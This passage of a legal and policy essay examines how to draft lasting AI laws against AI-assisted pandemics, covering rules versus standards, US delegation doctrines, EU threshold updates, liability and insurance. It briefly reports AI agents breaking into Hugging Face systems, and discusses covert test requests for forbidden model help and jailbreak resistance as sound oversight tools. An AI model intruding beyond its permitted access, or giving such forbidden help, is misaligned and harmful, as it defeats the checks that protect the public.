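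The wording made federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles possible, but it does not guarantee the protection. The standards ended after about 16 years, even though the wording had not changed. EPA had enough scientists to judge the danger, but that expertise evidently doesn't help if the people in charge no longer want to use it. A law that depends on an official's "judgment" is especially vulnerable to this.

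### Applying the three questions to a pandemic

| | Can anyone measure the result? | Are failures frequent enough to learn from? | Could the regulator judge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British workplace accidents | Yes, within days | Yes, more than 100 deaths a year | Largely, since many hazards are visible |
| British asbestos disease | Only decades later | Frequent, but too late to guide employers | Only once the science was clear |
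| New Zealand homes | Only after walls had rotted | Frequent, but hidden for years | Often not, for new designs |
| Volkswagen | Yes, on the road | Yes, on nearly every trip | Yes, but it relied on a laboratory test |
| Greenhouse gases | Emissions yes, harm only through models | The harm builds up gradually | Yes, until its leaders rejected the task |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Not before it happens | No | In part, if the government pays for experts |

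If a new rule halved Britain's workplace deaths, HSE would see the difference within a year. But legislators would learn almost nothing about the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic from a decade without one. To be 95% confident from the historical record alone that the chance is below 1% a year, they would need about 300 years without one, because 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. Even then, the early years would be of little use in judging the current risk, because the technology would have changed.

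By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, this favors management-based regulation, which is roughly what California and New York chose. The case for it is mainly that the alternatives are less suitable. In food safety, illnesses eventually reveal which plans were bad. There is no similar feedback on a plan to prevent a pandemic, so its quality depends on whoever reviews it, and New Zealand's experience shows the risk of relying on reviewers who have never seen the design fail.

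Britain's offshore oil rules are a closer model for AI law than its general duty. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required operators to write a "safety case" explaining how they control the danger of a major accident. HSE has to accept the safety case before a platform can operate, but under SB 53 a developer doesn't need anyone's approval for its plan. HSE also collects figures on oil and gas leaks, because explosions often begin with a leak but are too rare to provide useful statistics themselves.

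Approval is useful only if the reviewer understands the subject. A government can do more about this than about the other two questions, because it can hire virologists and people who test AI models. It would have to compete with the companies for these experts, who would need access to the models and to what the developers already know.

Officials could also look for the equivalent of a leak. They can't safely stage a pandemic, but they can test many of the safeguards against one. Inspectors could place disguised orders for dangerous DNA with a supplier, or use an ordinary customer's account to ask a model for forbidden help. If a supplier refused all of 300 such orders, officials could be 95% confident that it would fill fewer than 1% of similar ones, by the same arithmetic that required 300 years of history. They could learn this in a month and then set a performance standard for refusing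 such orders.

The inspectors would have to vary the orders and keep them secret, or suppliers would learn to recognize the tests, as Volkswagen's software did. The result would also hold only for the kinds of disguise the inspectors had thought of, so a supplier that refused all 300 orders could still fill an attacker's order that was disguised in another way.

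## Who supplies the detail and keeps it current

A law can tell officials to make sure DNA suppliers refuse dangerous orders, but someone still has to decide which sequences are dangerous, how to disguise the orders that test suppliers, and when suppliers have started to recognize the old disguises. A broad goal moves these decisions from the legislature to courts, agencies or companies, which may know more than legislators but answer less directly to voters.

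### When a rule is worth its cost

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the usual starting point for deciding who should supply the detail, and when. Louis Kaplow, a Harvard professor of law and economics, distinguishes rules from standards by whether somebody works out what the law requires before people act or afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create because someone has to research the answer in advance, while standards usually cost more to use because people have to predict what a court will decide, and then the court has to decide it.

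The better choice therefore depends partly on how often people will use the law. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detailed testing rule for AI models costs $20 million to research and write, while a one-sentence standard costs $1 million. For each model release, companies and officials spend $100,000 working out what the standard requires, or $5,000 checking compliance with the rule. The rule saves $95,000 per release, so it recovers its extra $19 million after 200 releases.

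A speed limit passes that test within minutes. If frontier developers release 50 models a year, the testing rule takes four years, or 200 releases, to pay for itself. If it goes out of date after two years, as a compute threshold might, it will have covered only 100 releases, and the standard would have been cheaper. Standards suit fast-changing technology for the same reason they suit rare events, because a rule would apply to fewer cases before it needed replacing.

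But the cost of drafting either a rule or a standard is trivial next to the cost of a pandemic, so it matters more which one makes developers more careful. Kaplow argues that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what it requires. This favors a rule, provided its tests detect the danger. A clear rule with the wrong tests could be worse than a vague standard, because it allows a developer that passes them to stop looking for the danger.

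Kaplow also separates when a law's details are settled from how complex they are. A rule can have many exceptions, and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Critics who call rules over-inclusive often mix the two issues by comparing a crude rule with a standard under which a judge considers everything. Draft A covers climate models because its drafter left out an exemption, and adding one would not turn it into a standard.

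### Standards without cases

Standards become clearer as courts apply them. Judges and juries have considered so many car crashes that a lawyer can often tell a client what "reasonable" driving means on an icy road. The people in the early cases pay the legal costs of settling the question, and later drivers can use the answer at almost no cost.

Under a law against AI-assisted pandemics, a court could learn what was unreasonable only after the law had failed to prevent a pandemic. Millions of people may have died by then, and developers will probably have replaced the model involved by the time of the trial.

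Under Draft B, the government could sue before anyone fell ill, because a developer breaks its duty by releasing a dangerous model. The court would then have to choose between experts who disagreed about the risk. Such cases would also be rare, and companies would settle some of them, which sets no precedent.

An agency could build up something like case law without any deaths by reviewing large developers' safety plans before each release and publishing its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. At 50 reviews a year, developers would have 250 decisions to consult after five years. The agency would have to withhold some of its reasons, since explaining how a model could help someone make a virus might be dangerous. Developers would learn from the decisions what the reviewers wanted, but they could be much less sure that the reviewers were right, because the decisions would be predictions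 that no outcome had tested.

### What US courts allow

Several constitutional and interpretive doctrines limit how a US legislature can delegate these decisions, and different doctrines create problems for different kinds of drafting.

The vagueness doctrine, which comes from the constitutional right to due process, bars laws so unclear that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid, or so open-ended that officials can enforce them arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". The main problem was that judges had to estimate the risk of an imagined ordinary version of a crime, instead of looking at what the defendant had done. The Court said it did not doubt laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Draft B's "foreseeable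 and material risk" resembles the wording the Court struck down, but Draft B applies it to real conduct.

Courts also tolerate more vagueness in business regulation with civil penalties than in criminal law. A version of Draft B that would send developers to prison is therefore the most vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, especially if prosecutors did not have to prove that the developers knew about the risk. Courts are stricter about vagueness in laws that restrict speech, and developers might argue that a model's output is speech.

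Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give away its legislative power, so it must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under this test in only one year, 1935. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), it upheld a Clean Air Act provision that requires EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A goal can therefore be an intelligible principle, although the Court added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader power.

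Several justices have since called for a stricter test, but in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) the Court kept the existing one and voted 6–3 to uphold a program that subsidizes telephone and internet service. The Court checked whether the law set both a general policy and boundaries on the agency's power. An act that told an agency to "prevent AI catastrophes" by any means would set a policy but hardly any boundaries.

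A private company helped to run the subsidy program, and the Court accepted this because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had the final say. A scheme such as Hadfield's regulatory markets would therefore invite a constitutional challenge if Congress let licensed companies write binding rules that no official could overrule.

The major questions doctrine is a more direct threat to evergreen law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of great economic and political significance. EPA had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" to push electricity generation from coal toward cleaner sources. Broad wording is attractive because an agency can apply it to things Congress did not foresee, but the doctrine makes judges suspicious when an agency does so on a large scale.

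Even without the major questions doctrine, courts may refuse to read new powers into an old statute. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that a 1977 act allowing presidents to "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let them impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three reached the same result through ordinary interpretation. Congress can reduce the risk of either kind of ruling by naming the powers it wants an agency to have, even if it can't name the technology. For example, it could state that the agency may prohibit the release of a model "whatever its design or method of training".

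For 40 years, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so an agency could update a law by replacing one reasonable reading with another. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide on the best reading themselves. Agencies now have much less room to update laws this way, because a statute's best reading doesn't change when the technology does.

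The decision endangers statutes that leave a word such as "material" for an agency to define. But the Court accepted that Congress can explicitly give an agency discretion. "A risk that the agency determines to be material" is therefore much safer wording than "a material risk", though a legislator might not notice the difference.

Rules issued under a valid delegation can still be challenged in court many years later. The Supreme Court held in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) that the usual six-year period for challenging a federal regulation starts when the regulation first injures the challenger. A startup founded in 2035 could therefore challenge a rule that an agency issued in 2027.

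| Doctrine | Drafting most at risk | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | A criminal ban on creating "unreasonable risk" | Civil penalties, or proof that the developer knew of the danger |
| Nondelegation | An order to "prevent AI catastrophes" with no limits | A stated harm, with limits on whom the agency may regulate and how |
| Major questions | Old, general words used to claim a drastic new power | A list of the agency's powers in the statute |
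| *Loper Bright* | An undefined term that the agency expects to interpret | An express power for the agency to define the term |

Of these, only vagueness applies directly to state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The others limit federal agencies, while state agencies are bound by state constitutions and courts, some of which are stricter about delegation. So *Loper Bright* does not explain why California's final law left out a power to update the compute threshold.

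### Changing a threshold in Brussels and Sacramento

The EU kept such a power. Article 51 of the AI Act tells the European Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold when that is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The procedure has four steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and drafts a "delegated act", a measure that amends or supplements a law without going through the full legislative process.
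2. It adopts the measure and notifies the European Parliament and the Council.
3. Either body has three months to object, and can extend that by another three.
4. If neither objects, the new threshold takes effect.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes the renewal. Elected politicians therefore have a veto, but the Commission can change the number without first assembling a majority.

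EU treaties restrict delegated acts to "non-essential" parts of a law, so the Commission could raise the threshold to 10^26 but probably couldn't switch to regulating companies by their research budgets. The Commission decides for itself when an amendment is necessary, so it can delay making one.

California's procedure is slower. The enacted SB 53 dropped the attorney general's power in the July 2025 draft and tells the state's Department of Technology only to recommend changes to the legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027. A legislator then has to introduce a bill, both houses have to pass it, and the governor has to sign it or let it become law. Most California statutes take effect on the following January 1, so advice from January 2027 would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest, when the threshold could be further out of date. An urgency bill can take effect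 at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

It is reasonable to want elected legislators to decide whether to lower a threshold tenfold, since doing so could bring many new companies under the law. But in California the old threshold stays unless legislators act, whereas in the EU a new threshold set by delegated act takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. An industry that benefits from an outdated threshold can therefore keep it in California by blocking the bill at any one stage.

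Congress could not copy the European veto exactly. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that one chamber can't overturn an executive decision by itself. Both chambers would have to pass a resolution and send it to the president, who would probably support the agency.

### Sunset clauses

A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it, so it can lapse simply because nobody acts. From 2007, for example, a US federal program required high-risk chemical plants to meet 18 performance standards for security against terrorists. The government set the results, such as keeping intruders out, and the plants chose how to achieve them. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend the program, but the Senate did not act in time, and the program lapsed even though Congress had not concluded that the goal was outdated or the standards were bad.

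A sunset clause can still be worth having when legislators suspect a law may be a mistake. It can win over opponents who would reject a permanent law, and it forces a debate once there is some evidence. But it requires supporters to rebuild their majority every few years, which is one of the difficulties goal-based law is supposed to avoid. The evidence may not help much either, since legislators can learn very little about the risk of a pandemic from a few years without one.

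Drafters could limit the sunset to the technical detail. Suppose Draft A's 10^26 threshold expired after three years unless an agency renewed or replaced it. After expiry, the testing duty would apply to any model whose developer had reason to believe it was as capable as models above the old threshold. Companies would want the agency to set a new number on time, because otherwise they would face a vaguer test. SB 53 gives large developers that want clear rules no similar reason to press for an update.

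### Conditional clauses

A conditional clause takes effect only when a stated event occurs. For example, a legislature could pass strict security rules for AI developers today that would apply only after a model reached a certain score on a test of biological knowledge. Leicht thinks this looks "elegant on a whiteboard" but works badly in practice. If an expert panel decides whether the condition has been met, companies cannot predict when the rules will apply. If the condition is a test score, a developer can manipulate the result.

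He also doubts that legislators would bother. A law that does nothing for years, and might never do anything, gives them little to show voters who are worried about AI now. That may matter less for pandemics, since a legislator can say that the law prepares for a disaster everyone hopes to avoid, though preparing for rare disasters isn't usually popular either.

Conditional clauses work in some fields. A US law from 1970 requires states to offer extra weeks of unemployment benefits when the share of workers claiming ordinary benefits reaches 5% and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. Officials already collect the figure, and no single employer or worker can do much to change it. A test score for an AI model is a much worse trigger because the developer may run the test and will bear the burden if the model does well.

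This suggests using triggers outside the developer's control. A law could require tighter screening once benchtop DNA machines fell below a certain price, or once more than 1% of officials' disguised orders got past screening. These triggers are narrower than "AI has become dangerous" and might miss a threat that arrived by another route. They would still answer part of Leicht's objection, because they are specific and not easy for an AI developer to manipulate.

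In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's high-risk duties start some months after it confirmed that supporting technical standards were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. The Digital Omnibus that became law dropped this condition and kept only the fixed dates. Companies can plan around those dates, but the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

### Schrepel's case for self-revising law

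A required review is the mildest updating mechanism, since it obliges someone to study the law but not to change it. Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, thinks the EU relies far too much on such reviews. In *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Network Law Review, 2025), he compares eight EU digital laws, including the AI Act, against fourteen criteria of adaptability. Six contain phrases such as "where appropriate" that make revision optional. Review cycles typically last three or five years. In all eight, only the Commission can start a revision, so national regulators who notice a problem can do no more than advise.

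Article 112, the AI Act's review clause, requires the European Commission to assess the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses every year and other parts of the act every four years. If technology has changed, the Commission may propose amendments but does not have to.

Schrepel rejects the whole idea of future-proof law. Waterproof materials are possible, he argues, because water always behaves in the same way, but AI develops abilities that nobody can predict from earlier systems. He would have law revise itself instead, along four lines:

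- Stable principles go into legislation, while technical thresholds go into instruments that officials can change quickly.
- Regulators receive continuous data in a form that computers can read, instead of occasional written reports.
- National authorities, technical bodies and civil society groups can each start a review when a set threshold is met.
- Regulators in different fields share what they learn.

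His first proposal is closer to goal-based law than his title suggests. He would leave liability and fundamental rights in the main statute, presumably because he expects them to last. Someone who wants the statute to set the goal and an agency to maintain the detail could agree with most of this.

His account of the AI Act is also too harsh in places. He says the Commission can use delegated acts to change only the annexes, but it can also use them to amend the 10^25 threshold, which is in the main text. He also says it can add uses to the high-risk list but not remove them. Article 7 allows removal if a use no longer poses significant risks and removing it would not reduce overall protection. His objection that everything depends on the Commission's willingness to act still holds after both corrections.

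Letting more people start a review seems worthwhile, even though a fixed threshold for starting one could be as easy to manipulate as any other trigger. A review started by mistake wastes some officials' time but doesn't keep a useful model off the market, as a mistaken ban could. Continuous data is a less convincing solution when the risk is a pandemic. A regulator can count harmful posts on a social network in real time, but nobody knows what data to track to tell whether an AI model has become more useful to someone making a virus.

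Frequent revision also costs money. In the invented example above, the testing rule saved $95,000 on each of 50 releases a year, or $4.75 million in total. On those figures, an annual update would be worthwhile if it cost less than $4.75 million, including what companies spent learning the new version. Some stability is valuable even when the existing rule is slightly wrong.

### From principles to rules

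In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose starting with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level, and replacing many of them with rules as people learn what works.

Under this approach, policymakers would consider each requirement separately, because one law can contain both broad and specific ones. They would first ask how specific a requirement could sensibly be, given how well people understand the risk and whether they know what behavior reduces it. Then they would ask whether the legislature, an agency or a standards body should supply the detail. That depends on which of them has the expertise and suitable incentives, how easily it can make updates, and whether anyone can supervise it.

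Schuett and colleagues apply this approach to nine safety practices. They think governments can already specify the kinds of information developers must report, but they would keep the duty to prevent misuse abstract because the best techniques are likely to change. Even a standards body might only set an objective, such as how well a model must resist "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around its safeguards), and leave the method to the developer.

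Regulators and independent experts would have to watch closely how companies interpreted the principles, and governments would urgently need to hire people who could do this. A developer might have to submit a safety case before deploying a new system, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices.

The proposal depends on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some are wrong. They assume, for example, that frontier developers are large enough to cope with legal uncertainty, which was reasonable when they had a handful of companies in mind. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, but admit that this is a problem for both approaches, since a company may interpret a broad principle to suit itself or look for loopholes in a detailed rule.

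The most doubtful assumption is that regulators can judge a company's safety practices much more easily than they can write rules. This is often true, just as a diner can recognize a bad meal without being able to cook. But New Zealand's building inspectors approved thousands of walls that later rotted, because they could not tell that an unfamiliar design was dangerous. An AI regulator might similarly accept a persuasive safety case because it cannot recognize the danger in an unfamiliar system.

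Schuett and colleagues point out that US nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. It began with specific rules and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did because the US military had developed the technology. With AI, the companies know more, which is a good reason both to begin with principles and to worry about who will check the companies.

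California's SB 53 requires developers to write safety plans, but no official has to approve them, and no agency has the job of turning good practice into rules. Without such an agency, a temporary principle could easily become permanent. A legislature could prevent this by directing an agency to consider requiring a precaution once most developers had adopted it. By then the rule would be easier to write, since companies would have done much of the research, and it would probably last longer.

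### A panel on what makes AI law last

Experts on European AI policy also considered regulators' capacity more important than wording in a 2025 survey. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a "Policy Delphi", a survey in several rounds that looks for disagreements among experts as well as agreement, whereas an ordinary Delphi study feeds the answers back to the panel to move it toward agreement. The lead author, Atte Ojanen, also wrote the 2025 article arguing that departures from technology neutrality had made the AI Act more future-proof, so the two works are not fully independent evidence about wording.

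The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part. Twenty-two people responded in the first round and 19 in the second, including 12 who answered both. Most worked in universities, think tanks or EU institutions. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

In the second round, the panel rated from 1 to 5 how important six factors were for keeping the AI Act future-proof. Eighteen people answered, so the highest possible total for each factor was 90.

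| Factor | Total score | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities to enforce the act | 80 | 4.4 |
| Updating the act through implementing and delegated acts | 71 | 3.9 |
| A technology-neutral definition of AI systems | 65 | 3.6 |
| A risk-based approach | 65 | 3.6 |
| Developing standards with industry | 64 | 3.6 |
| National "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision | 61 | 3.4 |

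In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too quickly for governments to keep up over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Only about a third expected the AI Act's risk-based approach to be future-proof.

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that lasting regulation depends more on political commitment and resources than on a law's technical details or scope. Enforcement resources lead by a fairly large margin for such a small panel. The gap between updating and a neutral definition is much less secure, because it would close if two people changed their ratings by three points each. Five of the 19 second-round respondents worked for the Commission or the Parliament and may naturally think public institutions need more money.

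The survey also collected opinions about the future when hardly anyone had experience of the AI Act in operation, so it can't show that better-funded laws last longer. Staff and wording also depend on each other, because the AI Office can't enforce a duty that doesn't apply to a model, and the Commission can update the threshold only because Article 51 gives it that power. A neutral definition of AI is only one feature of a law's wording, and the panel did not rate the value of a clearly stated purpose. Its answers are therefore little evidence of whether the AI Act would last longer if its duties referred directly to the disasters it is meant to prevent.

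## Whether new statutes are needed at all

If legislatures enact no new AI statutes, they have no new thresholds to keep up to date. Some writers accept the main premise of goal-based law, that human interests are stable, but conclude that existing law already protects those interests. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that technologies and marketing terms change rapidly but "Human interests don't." The law already bars killing people, whether with a hammer, a car or a threshing machine, so on this view there is no need for a separate law about killing them with AI.

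The piece also expresses doubt that legislators know what they are regulating. It suggests that Colorado's 2024 definition of an AI system is so broad that readers would struggle to exclude an ordinary light switch. That is an exaggeration, because the definition requires a system that "infers" how to produce its outputs, but much ordinary software might still qualify.

### The case for existing law

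*Law Proofing the Future*, by the law professor Gregory Dickinson, relies mainly on the common law, the rules that judges develop by deciding cases. Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Both are already goal-based, because they define a duty by the harm it should prevent and don't depend on a particular technology. Negligence law is close to Draft B with the word "AI" removed.

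Defamation is one of his best examples. Existing law could cover ChatGPT's false statement that an Australian mayor had gone to prison for bribery, because defamation requires someone to be at fault for publishing a false and damaging statement but has never required a human author. In 1983 a Georgia court applied libel law to a phone book that had printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear".

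Courts can also deal with machines that nobody fully understands. In 2013 a federal judge let litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software fault. When a type of accident ordinarily happens only through carelessness, a court can presume carelessness and leave the defendant to disprove it. If that is not enough, courts could impose strict liability, which makes a company pay even if it was careful.

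In *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue that early statutes entrench mistakes, and they compare durable, technology-specific AI statutes to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". A court decides one dispute and can refine its answer in the next, whereas a statute's mistakes apply to everyone at once. A statute's effects can also spread beyond the state that passed it. California's flammability rule for furniture became in effect a national standard, and potentially toxic flame retardants ended up in homes across the country.

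They also value lawsuits because trials reveal failures and tradeoffs that nobody could have predicted. Private plaintiffs sue to recover their losses regardless of what the president or an agency prefers.

Legislators, by contrast, have to guess. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much useful knowledge is scattered among individuals and cannot be collected in one place. Legislators who ask the largest companies for help may get rules that suit those companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor to the major ones, withdrew from the state. Regulators have distorted incentives too. If the Food and Drug Administration approves a harmful drug, the public blames it, but hardly anyone notices the patients who die waiting for a good one.

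Dickinson and Frazier would still allow "targeted, temporary statutes" for truly novel, systemic risks. AEI makes no such exception, and calls AI killing people a "tiny but grossly hyped possibility".

### How well the history supports it

Elevators are Dickinson's main example of courts coping while legislatures overreacted. Some of the statutes were silly. New York barred women from operating elevators before 7 a.m., and Minnesota required licensed operators only in cities of more than 50,000 people. But other statutes required safety clutches and automatic doors, which prevent two obvious kinds of fatal accident.

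The common law was also less ready for elevators than he suggests. One of his footnotes cites *Ziemann v. Kieckhefer Elevator* (1895), in which Wisconsin's highest court upheld the dismissal of a claim against a manufacturer because the plaintiff had no contract with it. New York's highest court abandoned that requirement for negligently made products in 1916, and other states took decades to follow. Until a state did so, injured people often had no claim against the manufacturer under the general principle of reasonable care.

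Dickinson's examples from printing and comic books are about fears of ideas, which are a poor guide to physical dangers. The comic book panic of 1954 produced no federal statute, because publishers adopted their own code to avoid one. He writes that the history of technology is not "a record of disasters narrowly averted by preemptive legislation". That may be true, but disasters that laws prevent are seldom recorded.

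Steamboats are a harder case for him. Boiler explosions killed many passengers in the early nineteenth century, and in 1838 Congress made an explosion evidence of the owner's negligence, much like the presumption that helps plaintiffs today. It also required inspections, but these were weak. The explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress set up a stronger system of federal inspectors, boiler tests and licensed engineers. Deaths from explosions then fell, though the system did not prevent the *Sultana* disaster of 1865, which killed more than 1,100 people. Liability had left considerable danger in place, even though there had been many accidents to learn from.

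The examples of sticky law are real, but not all of them support relying on the courts. California's furniture rule was a performance standard set by an agency. It required foam to withstand a small flame for several seconds and let manufacturers choose the chemicals. The state replaced the test in 2013, after nearly 40 years. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Dickinson and Frazier also criticize, names no technology. It requires agencies to study the effects of major projects. Dickinson and Frazier report that an average study may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, with little evidence of what it achieves. The act is a better warning about paperwork duties, such as SB 53's safety plans, than about technical thresholds.

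Dickinson's longest case study is the vaguely worded US anti-hacking law of 1986. Lower courts disagreed for years about whether it covered an employee who broke a workplace computer policy. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, 35 years after the law was passed. In *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had searched a license plate database for personal reasons, the Court narrowed the law, holding that using permitted access for a bad purpose does not by itself violate it.

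### Harm larger than a company's assets

Most of these examples involve harm that a defendant could at least partly pay for. A pandemic could cost more than a company has, and the company cannot lose more than that. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) explains that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that causes $100,000 of liability the same as one that causes $30,000, since either would take everything. Shavell also describes a utility with $100 million of assets that might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

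Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, equivalent to 500,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

> Expected harm: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion
>
> Highest expected liability: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The developer bears at most 1% of the risk it creates. That limit is its assets divided by the harm, so it is the same whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

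In Shavell's model, society wants to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, where *x* is the cost of care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident given that care, and *h* is the harm. Under strict liability, a company with assets *y* instead minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*) min(*y*, *h*), where min(*y*, *h*) is the smaller of the two. Once the harm exceeds the company's assets, any further increase in harm gives it no added reason to take care. Liability therefore gives a developer with less than $50 billion in assets the same incentive to prevent a $50 billion accident as a $5 trillion one.

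Suppose a $500 million precaution would halve the risk. It would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so the public would want the developer to take it, but under strict liability it would save the developer only $25 million. A negligence rule works better, as Shavell found, because a company that takes due care owes nothing. If a court would treat the precaution as due care, taking it would remove the full $50 million of expected liability, which is still only a tenth of the precaution's cost.

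MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that the comparison between the two rules depends partly on whether care takes money or only effort. Money spent on care is no longer available to pay victims, so care is in effect cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. This effect is tiny when the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000.

A richer developer would bear more of the risk, up to 20% if it were worth $1 trillion. But much of a company's market value is expected profit, which might vanish after such a disaster. Executives also have reasons besides lawsuits to be careful, such as not wanting to kill people, but liability is supposed to supply an incentive when those reasons aren't enough.

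Hayek's point about scattered knowledge also has less force here. Dickinson illustrates it with his decision about how much fire insurance to buy for his new house. He knows his own circumstances and bears much of the loss if he chooses badly. But people who would die in a pandemic have no say in how much risk a developer takes.

### Proving what caused a pandemic

A defendant can also avoid paying because nobody identifies or sues it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call this the "disappearing defendant" problem and distinguish it from a defendant's inability to pay. Both problems could arise with the same AI developer.

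Pandemic victims who sued an AI developer would have to show that someone made the virus, that this person used the developer's model, and that the model's help made a difference. Even the first could be hard to prove, since scientists and governments still disagree about the origin of the virus that causes COVID-19. If the attacker ran an openly available model on a private computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. The developer could also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, though that defense is weaker if the crime was foreseeable. Courts sometimes presume carelessness when an accident would not normally happen without it, but this would not help victims much, since pandemics can start without anyone being careless.

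If victims had a one-in-five chance of proving their case, the developer's expected liability would fall from $50 million to $10 million. Courts could in principle correct for this by multiplying damages by five, so that the cases victims win make up for the ones they can't prove. But that works only if the company can pay the larger sum, and this developer could not pay even the original one.

Courts would also have no earlier AI-assisted pandemics to learn from. Dickinson could fairly reply that courts would learn something from smaller cases. A lawsuit over a poisoning, for example, might establish whether developers owe a duty to strangers whom their users attack. But courts would learn much less from it about which precautions stop someone from making a virus.

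The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would call an AI system reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the humans and AI systems doing the same task. That could work for driving, which produces crashes every day, but it would be hard to apply to pandemics, because every model would have a perfect record until one caused a disaster.

Under the common law, a court can order someone to stop a nuisance, sometimes before it has hurt anyone, but the plaintiff usually has to show that serious harm is likely or imminent. A plaintiff who could show only a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm would struggle to win. In 1880 a New York court refused to treat an elevator in a commercial building as a nuisance in itself.

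California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion is some evidence for Dickinson's side, since older law gave the state a way to sue over an incident that officials thought SB 53 did not make reportable. But the claim came after the agents had broken in. Dickinson's general rule is that legal responses "should come after the harm, not before the idea", and the law should not wait for the harm when that harm is a pandemic.

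### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could keep relying mainly on liability and require developers to insure against it. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million in harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of coverage, the fair premium is $5,000, which the person must pay before any accident happens.

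For the $50 billion developer, $500 billion of coverage would cost $500 million at a fair price. If the insurer could see that the developer had halved the risk, it would halve the premium. The developer would save $250 million in premiums and $25 million in its own expected losses, which is too little to justify the $500 million precaution. Coverage would have to reach about $950 billion for the precaution to pay for itself.

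This depends on the insurer being able to observe the precaution. Shavell shows that if it can't, insurance can make people less careful, because they have less to lose in an accident. Insurers have no record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to judge precautions, just as New Zealand's insurers had no useful record of its new wall designs. AI insurers could hire virologists and inspect the models, but then they would be doing much of a regulator's job.

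Insurers can go bankrupt too, so one that could pay only $100 billion has little reason to worry about losses beyond that, whatever its policy promises. The government would probably have to back the largest policies, leaving taxpayers with the risk. US law already requires nuclear operators to carry insurance and caps their liability for an accident. A federal regulator also licenses the plants, so safety isn't left to insurers.

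Another option is to admit only companies with enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. Shavell finds that this may work better than insurance when insurers can't observe care, but it also shuts out some people whose work would do more good than harm. A requirement of $5 trillion would exclude almost every developer, and a much lower one would still favor the largest companies. Dickinson makes the same complaint about regulation in general. Either requirement would probably need a new statute, so neither supports the view that existing law is enough.

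### Damages for near misses

Courts could also make companies pay for disasters that almost happened. If police arrested someone who had used a model to make a dangerous virus but had not released it, a court could make the developer pay for the risk it took as well as any harm done. This would give the developer a reason to be careful while it still had money to lose.

To make the developer bear its full $5 billion of expected harm, the charge for each near miss would have to be $5 trillion divided by the number of near misses per pandemic. If there were 20 near misses for every pandemic, the charge would be $250 billion, which the developer couldn't pay. If there were 100, the charge would be $50 billion, which is all the developer has, so a single near miss would bankrupt it. A smaller charge could still be worth having because it would improve the developer's incentives.

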